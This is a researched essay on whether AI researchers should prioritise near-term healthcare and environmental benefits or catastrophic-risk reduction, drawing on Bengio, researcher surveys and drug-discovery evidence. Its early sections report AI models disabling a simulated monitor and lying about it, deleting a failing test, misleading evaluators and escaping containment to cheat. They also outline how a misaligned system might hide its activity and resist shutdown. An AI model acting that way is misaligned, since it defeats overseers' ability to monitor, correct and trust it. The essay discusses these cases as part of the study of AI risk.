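# Near-term benefits of AI in healthcare and the environment versus reducing catastrophic risk: which should move researchers, and do the two compete?

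## The two motives and the terms needed to compare them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which work in their field matters most. Some try to make AI systems more capable, because better systems could help doctors treat disease, chemists find drugs and governments protect the environment. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because they think advanced systems could otherwise cause a catastrophe. The disagreement raises the questions of which motive should carry more weight with a researcher choosing what to work on, and whether work towards one aim takes anything away from the other.

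### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has held both views. He shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for his part in developing deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI rests. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he published in August 2023, describes how his opinion of his own work changed. For most of a career that began in 1986, he saw research as a pursuit of knowledge with little bearing on society. When industry took up deep learning, he began to think about its social effects, mostly the good ones. He worked on applications in biomedical science, drug discovery and climate change alongside his fundamental research, and "continued to feel good about the focus of" his work.

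He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about losing control of superhuman AI, and understood the argument intellectually. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly long before then. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, followed by its successor model GPT-4, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He wrote that AI's benefits are "not sufficient to compensate" when the dangers include misuse as destructive as a nuclear war or a pandemic, or a threat to humanity's existence.

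On this account, Bengio's forecast changed while his values stayed roughly the same. Two researchers who care equally about human welfare can therefore choose opposite kinds of work because they disagree about timing and probabilities. The sentence about compensation also omits that a merely possible catastrophe outweighs a large and likely benefit only if it is probable enough, or if one holds that no benefit could justify any such risk. Bengio has since moved towards the stricter rule, writing in his October 2026 open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

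By then he had reorganised his work around the danger. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contribute. In June 2025 he launched LawZero (2025), a nonprofit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he now believed that a technical solution existed. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". The two statements are consistent if he doubts that companies will adopt a solution in time.

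### What each kind of work is, and what is at stake

**Capability research** is work that enables AI systems to do more tasks, or to do them better or more efficiently. An example is Bengio's work on attention, a technique that lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Attention led to the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

**Alignment research** aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. In one alignment experiment, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about having done so.

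The boundary between alignment and capability research depends on what one means by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings. On one of them, an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks users give it, so aligning a system means making it more competent and is no different from capability research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead defines "capabilities" as what a system can do and how well, and "alignment" as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. A coding assistant that can repair a fault but instead deletes the test that revealed it has the capability but lacks the alignment. Control is also distinct from alignment because, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula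 and colleagues, 2026) points out, people might still control an unaligned system if their safeguards were good enough.

A **near-term benefit** is a gain to people or the environment expected within about ten years from AI systems that exist or are close to existing. An example would be a treatment reaching patients two years sooner because a model picked out promising drug candidates.

**Catastrophic risk** is the chance of harm on the scale of a large pandemic, a nuclear war or worse. An AI system that helped a small group make and release a dangerous pathogen could cause such harm. **Existential risk** is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, for instance if AI systems took over and people never regained any say in their future. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly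 in 2022, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Under that definition, a permanent loss of control that left people alive would not qualify. AI is one of several sources of such risks. A US bill archived on govinfo lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

### How misalignment could lead to catastrophe

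Developers shape an AI system's goals through training rather than writing them out. As Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, they first train a model to imitate human text and then adjust it by trial and error, so that behaviour which scores well becomes more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers any better. In another, an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place kept going to that place after researchers moved the coin. Such a mistake is harmless in a game but becomes dangerous in a system that plans well, because staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding correction help with almost any goal. A capable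 system with the wrong goal would thus tend to hide what it was doing and resist shutdown, whether or not it had any experiences or feelings. If its operators had connected it to power grids, financial networks or large amounts of computing power, they might notice the problem only when they could no longer stop it, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid harming people in its way.

Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The report's contributors judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and called loss of control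 "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of its probability. Their main criticism was that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use. But the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Bengio was responding to newer incidents, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Those incidents fall far short of catastrophe, but they make it harder to attribute the earlier findings to artificial settings.

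Anyone who wants a number has to build it from guesses. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests breaking the guess into four, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
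- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: given *A* and either *B* or *C*, existing defences will hold.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracket gives the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, provided the two are independent. Suppose someone puts *A* at 50%, *B* and *C* at 20% each, and *D* at 90%. The bracket is then 36%, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or 1.8%. These inputs are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose others that raise or lower the answer by a factor of ten or more. The formula still helps to locate a disagreement. A person who doubts that superhuman AI is near and a person who trusts existing defences may both arrive at a low figure, but different evidence would change their minds.

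### What moves a researcher, what justifies the choice, and what the work achieves

A **motive** is what actually moves a person to do the work, which may differ from the reasons they give. Surveys of researchers mostly record the stated reasons. In the 2026 letter, Bengio describes himself less favorably than he had earlier, saying that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue with work he loved. The medical and environmental benefits were real reasons for that work, but they may also have comforted him.

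The motive for a choice and its justification are separate matters. Bengio's attachment to his research explains why he dismissed the risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk was. The same caution applies to him now, as the founder of an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being serious. He accepts this, and in 2023 he asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty. Whether a choice is justified depends on evidence about outcomes and on values. On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an **impersonal view**, the good lives of people who might never exist also count, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

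Effects can differ from both. A biologist who wants to prevent epidemics might publish a model that predicts which mutations help a virus to spread. If someone planning an attack uses it as well as vaccine makers, the effect may be terrible despite her good motive. An engineer who cares only about his bonus might find a fault that would have let an AI agent switch off its own monitoring, which his company then fixes. The first kind of case troubled Bengio, who told TIME in 2023 how hard it was to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

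### Counterfactual and marginal effects

A project's total effect is usually a poor guide to the effect of any one member. The **counterfactual effect** of a person's work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a team builds a diagnostic tool that prevents 1,000 deaths a year. Without a particular researcher, the team would have hired the next candidate and finished three months later. Her counterfactual effect is three months of the tool's use, or about 250 deaths prevented, which is a lot for one person but much less than the tool's total effect. A full estimate would also subtract the good she would have done in another job.

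The **marginal effect** is what one more researcher, or one more unit of resources, adds to a field. If 100 researchers prevent 10,000 deaths a year, the average is 100 each. If a 101st raises the total to 10,020, the marginal effect is 20. The marginal effect is often lower than the average because people take up the most promising problems first, although in a very small field it may be higher. Someone who fills a post that another person would have filled does not add this marginal effect, because the field does not become larger.

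Alignment research needs to be measured the same way, using a change in probability instead of a count of deaths. In the example above, work that raised the chance of defences holding from 90% to 91% would lower the risk from 1.8% to 1.62%. If 100 people produced that change, each lowered the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points on average. Doctors can count their patients, but nobody can observe a change in risk that small.

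### Narrow and general systems

A **narrow system** does one kind of task, such as predicting the weather or the structure of proteins. A **general system** can do many kinds of intellectual work. The main current example is a large language model acting as an agent, carrying out tasks with little supervision. Many of AI's results in health and climate come from narrow systems, while most arguments about catastrophe concern general ones. In his FAQ, Bengio grants that existing systems that are neither superhuman nor general-purpose are "already safe", if not always fair or accurate, and can be very useful. He worries about systems that outperform people across a wide range of tasks and have skills such as strategic reasoning, persuasion and hacking. Someone who improves a rainfall forecast adds little to that danger, unless the method can also be used in general systems.

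The line between narrow and general systems is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. It is narrow by the definition above because it cannot plan a project or write an email. Narrow systems can also be harmful, as the biologist's virus model shows, but in such cases the harm comes from people misusing them. Scientists increasingly use general systems for research, so a growing share of the benefits may come from the kind of system that worries Bengio.

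### The main positions

People who put benefits first believe that disease and environmental damage are hurting people now, that AI can reduce both, and that an uncertain future danger does not justify delay. Those who put risk first, including Bengio, believe that a catastrophe would be so bad and so hard to reverse that making it less likely should come before further gains.

Others see no real conflict. They argue that society will get the full benefit of AI only if it manages the risks, and that much research is a **joint product**, meaning work that advances both aims. How far they are right depends partly on how much the two aims compete for **rival inputs**, which are resources that cannot serve two projects at once, such as an hour of work or a chip.

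A last group thinks both sides exaggerate, because clinics and power grids change more slowly than software and the evidence for catastrophe is thin. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is sceptical of the danger at least. According to Goldman, he has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Uuk and colleagues only partly support this group. They advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources to it from risks with better evidence.

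## What AI researchers say moves them, and how far to believe it

Bengio and LeCun are two of the best-known people in a field with well over a hundred thousand published authors, and the rest may not think like either of them. Surveys give a broader picture, but neither of the two largest includes a question about why researchers do their work. Readers have to infer motives from answers about what AI will do to people, what is worrying about it and what deserves more effort.

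### Hopes and worries in the largest survey

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the larger of the two surveys from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They collected author names from 43,325 AI papers posted to a public repository since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of the authors at random. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire, a response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed forms with a record of consent, about 4.3% of the people invited. More than three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are a better guide to the views of academics than to those of people at the companies that build the largest models. The sample may also lean towards people who enjoy questions about technology and society.

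Of the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% consists of 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw roughly equal amounts of each, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which drew on the full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

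Respondents could also tick likely benefits on a list, and 75% chose better access to education, 72% easier jobs, 57% better access to healthcare and 55% help with household tasks. The healthcare option concerned access to care rather than new cures. Healthcare did better when the team asked how governments should change their funding for AI, where respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education.

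The team then asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers (about 126 people) and alignment and control in 4.0% (about 149). Some answers fell under more than one heading, so at most 7.4% of respondents named either. Only 1.3% named environmental harm.

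Respondents who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% against 1%). Bengio's own worries also grew after he revised his forecast.

### Why a main worry is not a probability

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. That fairly describes what comes to their minds first, but it does not show that they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

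Suppose one researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and is certain that AI already spreads misinformation. Asked for her main worry, she may well write "misinformation", because she sees it every day. Her colleague puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% but names it anyway, because nothing could be worse. A count of main worries would record only him as concerned about extinction, although she thinks it twenty times as likely. The headings also blur the line between catastrophic risks and other harms. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use, though a pandemic of that kind would be a catastrophe by any definition.

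In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and they published the journal version two years later. When asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Three other questions, each put to a random part of the sample, asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 41% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

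Most of these researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The two surveys are compatible, since a single researcher could believe that AI will do more good than harm, name fake news as her main worry and put the chance of extinction at 10%. Many seem to hold such mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive.

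Each team also has its own outlook. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future. The second objection has some force. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are not expert forecasters, and those respondents expected machines to be able to do all tasks about 70 years before they could do all jobs, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The UCL team would like policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks and more on harms that already trouble the public. Both surveys also predate the newest reasoning models and the agents whose escapes alarmed Bengio.

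### Concern that leaves the work unchanged

Concern about catastrophe may not lead AI researchers to work on preventing it. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, perhaps partly because most considered it harder.

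An older set of interviews helps explain the gap. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates discussed the main arguments with them and asked some whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

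Those who declined rarely said that catastrophe was impossible. They said it was not their problem because their interests, skills and positions lay elsewhere, or that they were too far from the forefront to be useful. Some first wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, a reason that is weaker now that such examples exist. The other reasons are ordinary facts about careers, which better evidence of danger does little to change.

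Ignorance of the arguments might be another explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal) or knew only the name, and 58% knew equally little about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

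Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but his data support this only modestly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. That correlation could also arise because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Knowing the concept was not significantly related to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. When Field gave respondents short texts on AI, some by authors who warn of disaster, their opinions barely changed.

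### What research papers give as reasons

Papers are another place to look for motives, because authors usually explain why their work matters. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They found that 68% mentioned no societal need. Another 17% mentioned one without explaining how the work was connected to it, and 15% made some case for the connection, though only 4% did so rigorously. One paper discussed possible harms. Performance was much more common as a justification, appearing in 96% of papers, and novelty appeared in 77%. Highly cited papers tend to offer general methods that other researchers can reuse, so these figures may be a poor guide to a typical paper on, for example, reading X-rays.

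Newer studies cover far more papers in less depth. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal particular values. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) found that the main research question concerned society in 12% of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. This category included healthcare, the environment, fairness and safety. The share was 8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists. The overall emphasis on society rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend.

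The share is higher in language research. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that almost 20% of recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) address one of the United Nations' development goals. Definitions vary too much between these studies to show whether the share has risen or fallen, but in all of them, work with a stated social purpose is in the minority.

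An author who leaves society out of a conference paper may still care about it. LeFevre and colleagues also found that established ACL authors were about three times as likely to address social good when they published outside the field's own venues. Nearly half of the social-good papers in those outside venues concerned health. Researchers may send applied work to medical journals because it fits better there, or they may mention patients when they expect readers to care about patients.

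A paragraph about benefits doesn't show that its author is devoted to them either, since several conferences now ask for a statement of a paper's impact on society. Markus and colleagues cite earlier studies in which authors emphasised benefits and neglected harms, possibly with peer reviewers in mind. Even when the social purpose of research is obvious, it may not be what interests researchers. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) analysed recent papers on automated fact-checking and found a growing emphasis on scientific exploration over application.

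### Curiosity, freedom, pay and standing

Studies of scientists in general have looked at curiosity and several other motives. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. They defined a "taste for science" as including an interest in basic research and a desire for independence, publication and peer recognition. A person could have all of these without wanting to help anyone. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* uses a broader definition that includes contributing to society. It found that industrial scientists and engineers with doctorates who had a strong taste in this sense produced more novel and more influential patents. But the definition also includes intellectual challenge and independence, so the result does not show how much the wish to contribute matters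 by itself.

What people give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. The economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once. He compared the offers made to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide any trade-off in a comparison between people. Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average than firms that didn't. Scientists who take the lower offer could be giving up money for the pleasure of taking part in science, or for the standing that publications bring, which may lead to better-paid work later.

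The 25% doesn't apply directly to AI researchers, who work in a very different job market, but the general point probably does. Someone who enjoys modelling proteins, sets her own agenda and has her colleagues' respect has enough reason to stay even if no patient ever benefits. So does someone who enjoys working out what happens inside a neural network and calls it alignment research. For such people, the good cause may only decide which of two interesting projects they choose. Gates's interviewees are consistent with this, since they cited their interests and positions when they turned alignment down.

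So social impact may well be a minor motive, but this is only a plausible guess, because neither of the two large surveys asked researchers to rank it against pay, freedom or curiosity. If the guess is right, arguments about which cause deserves priority will move fewer people than new jobs, grants and well-defined research problems would.

### Dario Amodei's two reasons

For some people the cause is clearly more than a tie-breaker. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems and also warns that such systems could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz about his father, who died in 2006 after a long illness. Amodei, then a graduate student in physics, turned to biology to work on human disease. His father's illness had killed half of its patients, but within about four years a new treatment allowed doctors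 to cure about 95% of cases. Amodei said that being called a "doomer" made him angry because he knew the harm that a delay in finding a cure could do.

His story is a strong argument for speed, yet he has also argued for precautions that could slow AI down. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks the benefits will come only if the technology stays under control. Still, the two motives must sometimes conflict, for instance when Anthropic decides how long to test a model before releasing it.

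The medical motive is hard to dismiss as publicity, because he changed subject about 15 years before Anthropic existed, when he had no company to promote. But he told the story when critics were accusing him of exaggerating the dangers, and it was useful to him then. The motive also explains his move into biology better than his later work on general AI systems, since someone who wanted only to cure diseases could have stayed in biology or built narrow tools for it.

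### Do cures serve company image, and catastrophe status or funding?

People understandably suspect companies of using medicine as advertising. In January 2025, executives announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Larry Ellison of Oracle spoke about cancer vaccines, and OpenAI's Sam Altman about curing diseases. The data centres would serve every kind of customer, but few other uses win as much sympathy as a cure for cancer. In an October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had said little about them partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

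The UCL survey suggests that hope for better health is not only company talk, because academics with nothing to sell share it. Overall, 57% of respondents ticked better access to healthcare. About 23% of respondents worked in industry or government, so even if all of them ticked it, at least 44% of the university and research staff must have done so too. This doesn't show whether the hope guides what companies do. To find out, we would need to compare the share of staff and computing power that a company devotes to medicine with the share of its publicity that is about medicine.

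The opposite suspicion is that warnings of catastrophe bring the people who make them attention, donations and jobs, and make a company's products sound powerful. Some evidence fits this suspicion. Field asked people to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and people who are already worried are more likely to choose safety work.

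At least 38% of the AI authors in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome, and few of their salaries can have depended on saying so. This suggests that the worry is not mainly self-interested. Seniority made little difference to the answers. Karanam reports that similar shares of academic and industrial researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk, which would be surprising if company staff were repeating a sales pitch. The 2023 survey also provides evidence against the worriers, since 55% of those asked thought that public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

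Promises of cures and warnings of disaster can thus both be self-serving, though neither seems to be only that. A company risks little by promising cures, but saying that its own product might cause a disaster gives regulators a reason to act and may put off customers. A statement that could hurt the speaker is usually better evidence of what the speaker believes. The exception would be a company that expected the new rules to hurt its competitors more.

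### Telling a motive from a rationalisation

A reason is a rationalisation rather than a motive if the person would have made the same choice without it and found another reason. We can't observe what they would have chosen, but several kinds of evidence would help.

One is a version of Stern's comparison. Suppose a researcher is offered $600,000 to improve a general model and $300,000 to develop a tool for hospitals. If she takes the second offer, something other than money matters to her, but it might be shorter hours or the freedom to publish. The comparison therefore has to use jobs that are alike in those respects but differ in how much they are likely to help patients. A study could make the same comparison for researchers who move into alignment, but where alignment jobs pay as well as any other, taking one is little evidence of what motivates them.

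A reason also deserves more trust if someone acted on it before it brought any reward, as Amodei did when he changed subjects, than if it first appears in a press interview. By this test Bengio's alarm looks sincere, since it took away his satisfaction with his earlier work well before LawZero had any money. His earlier belief in the benefits seems less trustworthy, as he has said himself.

Researchers' later actions are a better guide to what moves them than their stated intentions. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers and heard back from 82. Fifteen percent reported that the conversation had led them to do something new at work, and none of those people had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that researchers who declare an interest plan to act on it.

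The most revealing test of researchers' motives may be how they respond to bad news about their own projects. A researcher might spend three years on a tool for detecting tumours, only for a trial to show that it doesn't help patients live longer. If she wanted to help patients, she should want to know why, and be willing to drop the tool for something duller that works. If she keeps refining it and starts talking about its scientific interest, helping patients was probably not her main reason for building it. An alignment researcher faces the same test when a method meant to make models safer turns out only to make them more useful to customers.

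## What capability advances add to healthcare

A more capable AI system improves health only when its output leads to a drug, a diagnosis or a better decision in a clinic. Most of the steps in between depend on patients, regulators and health budgets, and AI shortens some of them far more than others. Medical gains from narrow systems are a weak argument for frontier capability research, which aims to make the most capable general systems more capable.

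### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, test the promising ones in cells and animals, and choose a candidate for trials in people. A regulator then reviews the results. If it approves the drug, doctors still have to prescribe it and someone has to pay for it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites estimates of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion for developing a drug.

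The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical figures for the three phases of trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats:

| Phase | Main question | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
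| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares in the last column shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

So far AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before these trials. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine, which builds its own AI tools for drug discovery, took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate for its lung drug rentosertib. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* estimates the usual time at 3 to 5 years. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico reports an average of 13 months across its projects, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Taken at face value, these figures put the saving at roughly 1.5 to 3.5 years. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions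 Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the rentosertib figures come from the industry itself.

General systems have started to do some of this early work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, the company's general system, designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. This result did need frontier capability research. But attaching to a target is an early step, and a protein that does so may still be toxic or useless in a patient.

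AI can do less to shorten clinical trials. Software that searches health records for eligible patients may speed up recruitment, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests, but a trial that measures one-year outcomes must still follow each patient for a year.

AI could also help by reducing how often drugs fail in trials. If better targets raised the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 33% to 50% and the other rates stayed the same, almost 10% of drugs would get through all three phases instead of 6%. The same number of candidates would then yield about 50% more successful drugs. It is uncertain whether AI does this. Bilodeau reports that the few AI drugs in trials have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so AI may have become good at designing safe molecules without yet being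 much better at identifying which proteins cause disease. One drug that AI had identified for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, failed in an early trial.

### Rentosertib, a test of AI from start to finish

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It is an unusually clear case of AI contributing to a new drug because AI supplied both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received.

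The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and the side effects that led patients to stop treatment were mostly liver problems or diarrhoea. The result that attracted attention was a secondary measure, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6) among the 17 on placebo.

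The gap between the two groups is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts that gap between slightly below zero and about 250 ml, so the drug may work well, but chance could also explain the difference. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life data as "largely inconclusive".

A phase 3 trial should settle the matter. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the first patient received a dose in September 2026, and Insilico plans to treat about 320 people for a year at 47 centres in China. The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 for the main results, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. This last stage alone will probably take more time than AI saved at the beginning.

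Insilico used narrow systems built to find drug targets and design molecules, so its result depended on capability research in the broad sense but not on frontier capability research. Narrow systems in biology often borrow methods that researchers developed for other purposes. AlphaFold 2, for instance, uses a form of the attention technique that Bengio worked on.

Even if rentosertib works, patients may gain less from it than the trial results suggest, because other treatments exist or are on the way. Two drugs that slow the disease have been available since 2014. ConsultantLive's *Deupirfenidone Slows FVC Decline* reports that a modified version of one of them reduced the loss of lung capacity by 91 ml compared with placebo over 26 weeks. Another drug, nerandomilast, slowed the decline in a year-long trial. No existing drug reverses the damage, so rentosertib would add a great deal if its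 early gains in lung capacity proved real and lasting. If it only slows the decline, many patients would have got a similar benefit from other drugs.

### No approved drug, and a disputed label

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

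If regulators approve the drug, newspapers may well call it the first AI-discovered medicine. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Nimbus's scientists used machine learning together with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein they aimed at was already a known target.

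There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as an AI drug. Rentosertib qualifies on almost any definition. An asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, also in phase 3, is harder to classify because the company says only that it "optimized" the antibody with AI. The benefit of AI in the case of zasocitinib depends on whether Nimbus would have found the drug without machine learning and, if so, how much later. Nimbus used narrow AI software and had the compound two years before ChatGPT came out.

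Investors expect much more. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026, before any of its drugs had entered a trial (pharmaphorum, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round*, 2026).

### Reading mammograms

Software that reads medical images can reach patients sooner than a new drug, because hospitals can add it to screening they already do. It also has some of the strongest evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish team randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas.

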